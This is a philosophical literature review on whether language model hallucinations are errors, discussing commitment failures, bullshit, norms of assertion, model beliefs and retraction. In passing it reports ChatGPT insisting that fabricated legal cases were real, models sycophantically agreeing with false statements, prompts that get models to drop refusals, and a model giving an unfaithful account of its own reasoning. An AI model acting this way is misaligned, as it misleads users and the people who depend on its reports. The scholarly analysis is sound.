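In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model gives a false answer even though it already assigns substantial probability to the right one. These differ from cases in which the model has never encountered the fact, such as a person's birthday. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, all of which had gone through instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions, and the researchers counted an answer as false if it contained none of the accepted names.

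The same answer can begin with different tokens. For one question, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and a model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131. All the correct beginnings together had a probability of 0.501. But the program always chose the single most probable token, so it chose "Mos", which had a probability of 0.312 and began a wrong answer.

Yeom and colleagues call a false answer a commitment failure if the model gave the possible beginnings of a correct answer a combined probability of at least 0.2. The larger models gave fewer false answers overall, but a larger share of them were commitment failures, with 16 per cent for the smallest models and 47 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

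These percentages probably overstate how often a model favoured the right answer or came close to it. In about 80 per cent of the commitment failures, the first token fitted the right answer and the model went wrong afterwards. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model outputs "Adam Levine", the high probability of "Adam" may have been due to Levine, not Smith. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish these possibilities. The clearer cases, in which the first token fitted no correct answer, made up only 2.9 to 10.2 per cent of all false answers.

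Even in the clearer cases, the wrong token was usually more probable than all the correct beginnings combined. In the study, it was 1.13 times as probable in the smallest models, 1.45 times in the largest Llama model and 1.65 times in the largest Qwen model. The cathedral example, where the correct beginnings were more probable in total, is therefore not typical.

Some of these answers might also be mistakes by the model's own standard. A woman who says "Tuesday" when she means "Wednesday" makes this kind of mistake, and she would correct it if she noticed. The cathedral case is a little like this if we take the total of 0.501 as the model's opinion and "Mos" as a failure to express it. But the rule of choosing the single most probable token is as much a part of the program as the probabilities are, and nothing in the program treats the total as what the output should express. The researchers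 computed the total from a list of accepted names. They suggest a new rule that would group different names for the same thing, which would correct some of these false answers. Under the present rule, the program gives the same wrong answer each time, so it doesn't depart from a stable disposition as a person does when she forgets to carry a digit in addition.

The comparison with a slip is even weaker for the largest models. Suppose a model gives a wrong beginning a probability of 0.57 and the correct ones 0.35, and outputs the wrong one. We would say that a person who hesitated between two answers and picked the wrong one was mistaken, not that she misspoke. The model's case is similar because it output the beginning to which it had given the higher probability.

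Yeom and colleagues also deny that a confident hallucination is "a momentary slip". They compared the tuned models with versions that had only been pretrained. In the clearer cases, the probability of the wrong token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.30 in the pretrained versions. They conclude that instruction tuning makes large models commit more decisively to an answer, whether right or wrong.

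The researchers also trained a simple probe to predict, from a tuned model's internal state before the first token, whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be right. Given one right and one wrong case, the probe ranked them correctly between 61 and 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model's state therefore contains some information about whether its answer will be wrong. This doesn't establish that a wrong answer is an error by the model's own standards, because the researchers had to label the wrong answers to train the probe, and the result doesn't show that the model itself used this information to assess its answer.

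The study covers answers of one to three tokens in two families of models. It doesn't cover closed models, because their first-token probabilities aren't available.

### Whether hallucination is an error or normal operation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls false answers errors throughout, but other writers have described them as normal operation. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, makes the same point about training that Kirmer made with the green cheese example. It argues that because developers train models to predict the next word, a model "cannot be said to be 'wrong'" as long as its text is plausible. Yet it also warns that "incorrect legal advice" from a model could expose people to financial harm or criminal liability. The claim that a model cannot be wrong is at most true of the model as a predictor of text. A client who asks what the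 law is wants a correct answer, and the article uses that standard when it calls legal advice "incorrect".

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in which what a token contributes depends on its relations to other tokens. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that nothing in these relations connects the tokens to a world where, for example, some events come before others. A model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle may therefore write a fluent explanation, though Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. They conclude that hallucination is a limit of the design, "not a random slip".

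They offer little evidence for so strong a conclusion. They claim that a transformer cannot decline to answer, but a model can output "I don't know" like any other sequence of tokens. They also report that the same model often gives the right dates for both men when asked directly, and that the best current models are less likely to get this question wrong. They attribute the improvement to added filters that leave the underlying limit in place. Still, if training can change which falsehoods a model produces, the design alone doesn't determine them. Even if it did, the claim that Aristotle learned from Galileo would still be false. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of hallucination in question answering, treats a similar response as a failure. It uses the term "reality violation" for cases where a model answers part of a question about an impossible situation without pointing out that the situation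 is impossible.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues for tolerance on different grounds. Any learner has to generalize from past experience to new cases, and in a world without fixed limits, no amount of experience guarantees that it will do so correctly. Xu's example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning until the day it is slaughtered. Always answering "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because a system given "1 + 1 = 2" and "x × 2 = x + x" ought to be able to work out 1 × 2. Xu therefore thinks people shouldn't dismiss hallucinations as entirely "wrong", because this risks "an overly anthropocentric standard", and compares them to optical illusions, such as a picture of a chessboard in which two squares of the same grey look different because one seems to be in shadow.

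The comparison supports less than Xu wants it to. A person's eyes and brain may be working properly when she looks at the chessboard, but if she says one square is darker, her statement is false. Xu himself classes hallucinations as errors. He divides them into false memorisation, where an output conflicts with something in the training data, and false generalisation, where an output is wrong on a new case. He thinks developers can in principle correct the first kind but can never rule out the second.

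Xu also excludes errors that come from changes in an outside standard. He describes a tester who asks for 1 + 1 and, whenever the model answers, declares that the right answer is something else, first 3, then 4, then infinity. An earlier proof that hallucination is inevitable relied on a similar scenario, and Xu rejects it partly for this reason. The tester seems to have no standard at all, since he abandons each answer as soon as the model gives it.

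*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) argues that models and people produce errors together, and that error is "not solely a property of model behavior". In three rounds of tests, people assessed answers from several language models and often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, the assessors relied more on how an answer looked and let well-written false answers pass. These results support a narrower claim, that people help errors go unnoticed. The researchers could report that an assessor accepted an erroneous answer only because they had already counted it as erroneous, whatever the assessor thought.

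*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) defines hallucination by comparing two sets of propositions. The first contains everything an idealised person in the user's situation could draw from reliable human-made content. The second contains everything a user would take the model's output to state. The model hallucinates if the second set includes anything the first does not. On this definition, a model can answer a new sum correctly without hallucinating, because a person could have worked out the answer from reliable sources.

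The test is stricter for ambiguous questions. If users in different situations could send the same prompt, the safe output contains only what reliable sources support for all of them. A model given the question about phones would have to say only what is true of both landlines and mobile phones, or presumably ask which the user means.

Floridi and colleagues regard hallucinations both as intrinsic to how language models work and as failures. These views are consistent because the standard for failure comes from human sources and what people could justifiably conclude from them, not from the model's workings. Floridi and colleagues think a model's apparent grasp of meaning also comes from human experience and practices.

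Their standard is warrant, meaning support from reliable sources, so a false statement can meet it and a true one can fail. If every reliable source gives the same false date for a battle, a model that repeats the date has stated a falsehood but hasn't hallucinated. A model that correctly guesses Colin Merivale's birthday has hallucinated, because no source supported the date. Under the scoring rule in OpenAI's paper, that guess earns a point. Examiners who wanted to discourage such guesses would have to look at how the model reached its answer, or ask about enough birthdays for the wrong guesses to outweigh the lucky ones.

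## Whether language models are themselves bound by norms, since 2022

Since 2022 several writers have asked whether a language model could itself be bound by norms, as a person is. Examiners who take points off a model for a false answer are applying their own standard to it. A bookkeeper who writes 13 for 7 plus 5, by contrast, ought to have added correctly whether or not anyone checks. The question is harder to dismiss for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model in a conversation, unlike a classifier, can give reasons for its output, answer an objection and withdraw what it wrote.

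### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, discusses the sentence "There is a tiger." A program that captions photographs learns to output this sentence when a picture has certain visual features. If its captions agree with the ones people wrote, it conforms to a norm. Schlangen thinks a person who says the sentence does more. If she sees a tiger, she ought to believe that there is one, and if she believes this, she ought to believe that there is a mammal. If she wants to tell an English speaker about it, she ought to use those words. Her words commit her to all of this, and others can hold her to it.

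Schlangen uses the term "norm participation" for treating norms as reasons that speakers can give, ask for and dispute. When a speaker appeals to a norm, others can deny that its conditions hold, or they can challenge the norm itself by asking "Says who?" In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to choose between two norms when it ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although biologists class them as fruit. Schlangen also cites a study of several languages in which people tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes.

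Schlangen held that the systems of 2022 could only conform to norms, because developers optimised them for accuracy. To the objection that nobody would need to correct a sufficiently accurate system, so conforming would look the same as taking part, he replied that this assumes a single correct set of norms, which developers could find in their data. A word like "weed" probably has no such set, since a gardener and a botanist may sort the same plant differently, both with good reasons. The reply is less persuasive for 7 plus 5, where the norm isn't open to negotiation. To show that a system that always added correctly would still only be conforming, Schlangen needs his other claim, that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" if its commitments turn out to be unwarranted.

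Schlangen also suggested that a system would come closer to participation if it maintained a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to corrections. Chatbots now routinely explain themselves and respond to corrections, though unevenly. Their explanations can be false, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 to get 95, although it had used another method. But Schlangen requires only that a speaker can give reasons afterwards, not that those reasons describe the process that produced her words. By his standard, recent models may already take part in norms to some degree. Lane's stricter requirement, that a person must act partly because of an awareness of the rule, would exclude the Haiku example.

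### A place among those who answer for what they say

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that any such behaviour could be enough. On his account, three things hold of every exchange between a person and a language model:

- Only the person who receives an output enforces standards of correctness.
- Only people bear commitments and answer for the consequences.
- An output counts for something only if people take it up, even if they then reject it.

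Fenoglio accepts that people can judge a model's output to be wrong, but he thinks the model undertakes no commitment "whose failure would count as its mistake". To undertake one, it would need a position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlement to make claims. If a model outputs that Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, the output is an error only by the reader's standard. The same would be true of a more capable model, though more readers would be tempted to forget it.

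Evidence that models can monitor themselves seems to count against Fenoglio. He discusses research in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked. He also discusses an experiment in which Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and measured the effect on their reports about those states. Lindsey found that the models had a limited and highly unreliable ability to report the concepts. Fenoglio replies that such results concern causes and effects inside a system, whereas a commitment is a position among other participants. He adds that he deliberately chose a criterion that no behaviour could satisfy.

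His reason is that, according to Wittgenstein's and Kripke's arguments about rules, no fact about an isolated system determines whether a norm applies to it. This is equally true of people, including the woman who answers 125. If a norm applies to her because others hold her to her answers, we need to ask whether people could hold a model to its answers in the same way. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make this possible and denies only that a machine could do so on its own. Few people think a company has a mind, but it can make binding promises, partly because a court can take its money. A language model has nothing comparable to lose. Users can stop trusting it and developers can withdraw it from service, but the developers bear the loss.

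The claim that only people enforce correctness is also doubtful. A program that checks mathematical proofs can reject a model's proof before anyone has read it. Fenoglio could correctly answer that people wrote the checker's rules and decided to rely on it, but this supports only the weaker claim that people set the standards, even when they don't apply them.

### Boundaries that nothing can outweigh

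In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Radha Sarma argues that norms can govern a system only if its architecture meets two conditions. The system must treat some boundaries as ones that nothing else can outweigh, and it must have a mechanism that stops whatever it is doing when it is about to cross one. On Sarma's account, a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm stops because continuing is impermissible, not because she has calculated that stopping scores higher.

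Sarma argues that models trained on human preferences fail both conditions. Developers combine accuracy, politeness and everything else they want into one number, the reward. If accuracy adds 100 to the reward, a system that maximises the reward will give up accuracy to gain 101 from user satisfaction. Sarma's main example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT to verify the cases, it replied that they were real. Sarma denies that it malfunctioned, because it produced the kind of confident, helpful text that its training rewarded. A system with the right alarm would have stopped for lack of evidence.

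Sarma claims to derive these conditions from the limits of physical systems, without stipulating them. The derivation runs roughly as follows.

1. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing power, so it needs mechanisms for selecting its input, for starting and stopping work, and for simplifying.
2. These mechanisms sometimes fail, so a system that norms govern needs a monitor that can halt it.
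3. If the monitor works by inference, it relies on the same capacities that may have failed. It then needs a second monitor, which needs a third, and so on.
4. Therefore the monitor must interrupt the system directly, as pain makes a hand jump back from a hot stove.

The regress in the third step shows less than Sarma needs. A direct alarm can fail too, as when nerve damage leaves someone's hand on the stove, so it needs checking as much as an inference does. The regress shows only that every system has to rely on something unchecked. The pilot also has to compare two readings before she can notice that they conflict, and an engineer could program an autopilot to do the same. (Sarma would regard this as management from outside, because a programmed rule covers only the cases that somebody has listed.)

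The demand for fixed boundaries doesn't seem to follow from these steps. A system could have a reliable alarm and still trade off what the alarm protects for other things. People often do this with norms they take seriously, as when a woman lies to the men chasing her friend. If responding to norms requires boundaries that nothing can outweigh, then a system that trades everything off doesn't respond to norms, but this conclusion comes from the definition and depends little on the limits of physical systems.

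Sarma also needs the premise that maximising an objective determines everything a language model does. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) reject a similar inference, that a model does nothing but predict tokens if it was first trained to predict them. They call this the redescription fallacy. It confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. The same applies to reward. It helps to shape a model's parameters, which produce probabilities for the next token, but the finished model usually computes no reward when it answers a question. Nor does a trained system always pursue the reward used to train it. The agent that ran past the coin in a video game lost reward by doing so. Sarma notes that human brains evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but don't calculate reproductive success from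 moment to moment. It is hard to see why training could not have a similar result.

In answer to another objection, Sarma points out that one can describe any behaviour as optimisation, even self-sacrifice, so the description can't settle what makes norms possible. That seems right, and it also weakens a reply Sarma could make about language models, that a program which picks the most probable token is still maximising something. How models behave is better evidence. Models trained on human preferences often agree with users' false statements, and some prompts get them to drop a refusal. Many trained boundaries therefore fail under pressure, though it doesn't follow that all of them must.

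### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's false claims are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations, because its designers built it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact, without any concern for truth.

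If they are right, it seems odd to call the false claim a mistake. A man at a party who invents an answer to sound clever wasn't trying to get it right, but he has still said something false, and people may blame him more than they would blame someone who was honestly mistaken. Sarah Fisher, a philosopher who argues that language models can bullshit, writes that bullshitters undermine both the norm of truthfulness and the status of truth. This criticism would make no sense if the norm didn't apply to what they say. So indifference to truth may rule out an honest mistake without exempting a statement from the norm.

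Frankfurt notes, in a passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit need not be false. On the view of Hicks and colleagues, ChatGPT's true answers are therefore bullshit too. The term therefore doesn't distinguish "Aristotle taught Alexander" from "Galileo taught Aristotle", and we need another word for what is wrong with the sentence about Galileo.

Frankfurt also thought that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is doing. Hicks and colleagues allow for a "soft" kind of bullshit that requires only indifference, and their *Correction* (2024) repeats their doubt that chatbots have any intentions at all. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit something that isn't an agent.

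Defenders of applying the concept of bullshit to language models disagree about whether the models themselves are bullshitters. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defines bullshit as a way of producing statements, so any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, regardless of their accuracy, yields "bullshit without bullshitter". If so, we should presumably criticise whoever set up the process. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats language models as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and proposes an index to measure how indifferent they are to truth.

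An index of indifference to truth makes sense only if indifference comes in degrees, which is a problem for any general claim about language models. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that training on human preferences selects a model's internal states partly because they contribute to factually accurate outputs. Rewarding correct mathematics and code selects for accuracy more directly. By the definition in *The Polite Liar*, training that rewards accuracy doesn't produce bullshit. A single model could then be sensitive to truth in arithmetic but indifferent to it when asked for an obscure birthday, so a wrong sum might be a mistake in a fuller sense than a wrong birthday.

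### Who asserts what a model outputs

Someone who asserts something vouches for it, and many people think she shouldn't do so without good evidence. Sarma compares a witness who says "The defendant was at the scene" with a courtroom recording of the same words. Both can be accurate, but only the witness has given testimony. Similarly, whether a norm of assertion applies to ChatGPT's invented court cases depends on whether anyone asserted that they existed.

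Cappelen and Dever, whose 2025 work Millière and Buckner summarise, would probably say that ChatGPT answers questions. People who use language models say quite literally that the model answered their question, and they are normally reliable at recognising answers. Cappelen and Dever think this gives us good reason to believe that the model did answer and, because answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, that it has those too.

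An objector could point out that people also say their car's navigation system told them to turn left, and few conclude that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a language model goes on to explain, qualify and defend its outputs, so the description fits far more of its behaviour. Their argument then depends on how consistent that behaviour is. Millière and Buckner report the worry that models' answers change too much with the wording of a prompt to reflect stable beliefs.

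Alternatively, a model's outputs may be assertions by someone else. When a press officer reads out a false statement, her company has asserted it and has to retract it, whatever she believes. Schlangen similarly argues that users of a language system will assume somebody takes responsibility for its outputs, and since the system can't, the organisation that deploys it must. A norm of assertion would then apply to the model's sentences but bind the organisation.

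The comparison is imperfect, because somebody at the company approved the press officer's text, whereas nobody at OpenAI approved the invented cases. But a firm can be answerable for what a sales assistant tells a customer, even if no manager approved her words, because the firm gave her the job of serving customers. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions seems to be in the same position.

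It is less clear who vouches for an answer when someone runs a freely available model on her own computer. Perhaps nobody does, and then the answer can be false without anyone breaking a norm of assertion. Schlangen notes that a search engine leads people to sources with their own reputations, and that a model used as a store of knowledge removes this link to sources without replacing it. In *Mata*, the lawyers vouched for the model's answer by submitting the brief, which asserted to the court that the cases existed.

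### States that could be incorrect

A model might also have beliefs that are false whether or not it asserts anything. Millière and Buckner list four conditions, proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein in 2024, for calling an internal state belief-like:

- It tracks the truth.
- It is logically consistent with other such states.
- Researchers can read it with the same method in different subject areas.
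- The model uses it to guide its outputs.

Current methods don't meet this standard. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal state. These did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had probably learned to detect a property that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple, affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

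A model's confidence is no easier to measure. According to the survey, Keeling and Street argued in 2025 that all three main methods are unreliable. If researchers ask a model for a percentage, the reply depends partly on chance in how the text is generated. If they count how often it repeats an answer, the count depends on settings that the user controls. If they use the probability of a token, they aren't measuring a degree of belief in a proposition, since an answer such as "Saint Basil's Cathedral" could begin with several different tokens. Someone who thinks that models are never in error but only miscalibrated may mean that a model's own opinions are too confident. They would then have to identify those opinions, which is about as hard as identifying the model's beliefs.

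For simpler states, Millière and Buckner describe a test that could distinguish misrepresentation from other faults. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Researchers can train a probe to detect whether the model's internal state represents the subject as singular or plural. If the probe reads "plural", they change the state until it reads "singular", leaving everything else alone. If the model then outputs "is", this is evidence, though not proof, that it had misrepresented the subject and that this caused the wrong verb. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, the fault would probably lie in a later step, as when a learner of English recognises a dog but uses the wrong word for it. Millière and Buckner add that the test relies on a theory of what the state is supposed to represent, usually one that appeals to selection during training, and such a theory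 alone does not imply an "ought".

Another approach starts from the theory that a word such as "scarlet" gets its meaning from its connections with words such as "red" and "colour". Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn these connections because people's texts are full of evidence about them. Unlike Brandom's parrot, a language model usually treats "That's red" as ruling out "That's green". If it described the same wall as red all over and green all over, it would violate a connection that it otherwise follows. Millière and Buckner think it unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them without their normative force. Whether a model retracts anything when its outputs conflict is therefore relevant.

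### What a retraction would have to show

Because a language model's input includes its own earlier words, a model that has written "There are 3 L's in SPELL" can continue with "That's wrong, there are 2." A classifier that gives one dog two different labels can't do this. The language model seems to have recognised an error, but it might have produced the correction for another reason, such as a user's doubtful reply.

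Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. After every answer, a user asks, "Are you sure?" The figures in the table are invented.

| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn, out of 30 | Right answers withdrawn, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 56 |
| B | 24 | 7 |

Both models withdraw 80 per cent of their wrong answers, but A also withdraws 80 per cent of its right ones. Only B's retractions depend on whether the answer was wrong, while A's are just a response to being questioned. Researchers have good reason to check for A's pattern, because language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the facts. ChatGPT failed in the opposite way in *Mata*, where it maintained that invented cases were real when asked directly.

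B's record would still be limited evidence, because the user's question is a hint that something may be wrong. A correction that nobody prompted would be better evidence, though it might only be a habit of style. Texts in which people work through problems often contain remarks like "Wait, that can't be right", and a model could reproduce them without having detected an error. Millière and Buckner report that the logical validity of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is correct. Some models did better after training on nonsensical reasoning.

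Experimenters would therefore have to intervene. They could insert a false step into a sound solution and see whether the model marks only that step as wrong. They could also remove the internal information that distinguishes right from wrong answers and see whether the corrections stop. The probe that Yeom and colleagues trained didn't show whether models use such information.

A retraction should also affect what the model does next. Someone who admits that a wall isn't green gives up whatever she concluded from thinking it was. A model with unchanged parameters may repeat its wrong answer in a new conversation. Schlangen mentions a system that addresses this problem by recording corrections to the "beliefs" that researchers extracted from a language model. Repeating the answer doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise its mistake the first time, since a person with severe memory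 loss can notice a mistake today and make it again tomorrow.

Chatbots often apologise when they retract an answer, but the apology is little evidence that the answer was wrong. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that people don't expect apologies to track the truth as they expect assertions to, so chatbots' apologies aren't bullshit in Frankfurt's exact sense. Apologies can fail in other ways, but the paper regards chatbots as indifferent to those failures too. "Sorry for the confusion" could follow a right answer as easily as a wrong one. The corrected claim is more informative, because someone can check whether it is true and what caused it.

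A model that passed all these tests would have kept a standard fixed and rejected its own output for failing to meet it. That is most of what Schlangen requires of a participant, and well beyond what Husserl's calculating machine does. Fenoglio would still deny that the model had made a commitment, because he accepts no behaviour as proof of one. Sarma holds that observers can establish that the required alarm is absent, but never that it is present. These positions are consistent, but they make a model's record of correcting itself irrelevant. That is hard to accept, because we rely on the same kind of record to decide whether a child has begun to understand a rule.

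### When people adopt a model's regularities

Model outputs can also change norms. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that people used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, models had helped to produce about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases. A phrase that models use often can become common in this way, but being common doesn't make it correct. Liapis and Panagopoulos name three signs that a regularity has become a norm: people correct departures from it, people expect one another to follow it, and institutions write it into templates or guides.

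Liapis and Panagopoulos imagine teachers who adopt a model's phrases for giving feedback, reuse them in several classes and eventually add them to the rubric for marking essays. A pupil who writes differently may then lose marks. They don't claim that this has happened in any particular school, and they don't attribute normative authority to the model's outputs. The phrases became a norm because teachers adopted them, and that norm binds the pupils even if the model that produced the phrases is bound by none.

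The change also affects how people judge models. If the school tests a language model against the new rubric, the model will do well partly because a model produced the rubric. Wording that fell short of the teachers' old standard may meet the new one even though the model's parameters are the same. The earlier outputs still fell short of the standard at the time, just as the driver still broke the old speed limit.

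Copying a model's outputs can't change some standards. If enough people copied a classifier and called small dogs "cats", the word would eventually change its meaning and the label would become correct. But the animals would be no different, and calling them cats in the word's present sense would still be wrong. Similarly, repeating the claim that Aristotle was a pupil of Galileo could not make it true, but could put it into sources that people regard as reliable. A test that judged answers by those sources would then count the falsehood as correct.

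Because a few models serve very large numbers of people, Liapis and Panagopoulos expect many writers to choose from the same suggestions and push the language in the same direction. People can also resist this influence, as when "delve" became less frequent in the abstracts of scientific preprints after it became known as a sign of ChatGPT. Language also changes without models, so a new phrase in a rubric may not have come from one. To find out, researchers would have to estimate how people would have written if they had never adopted anything models produced.
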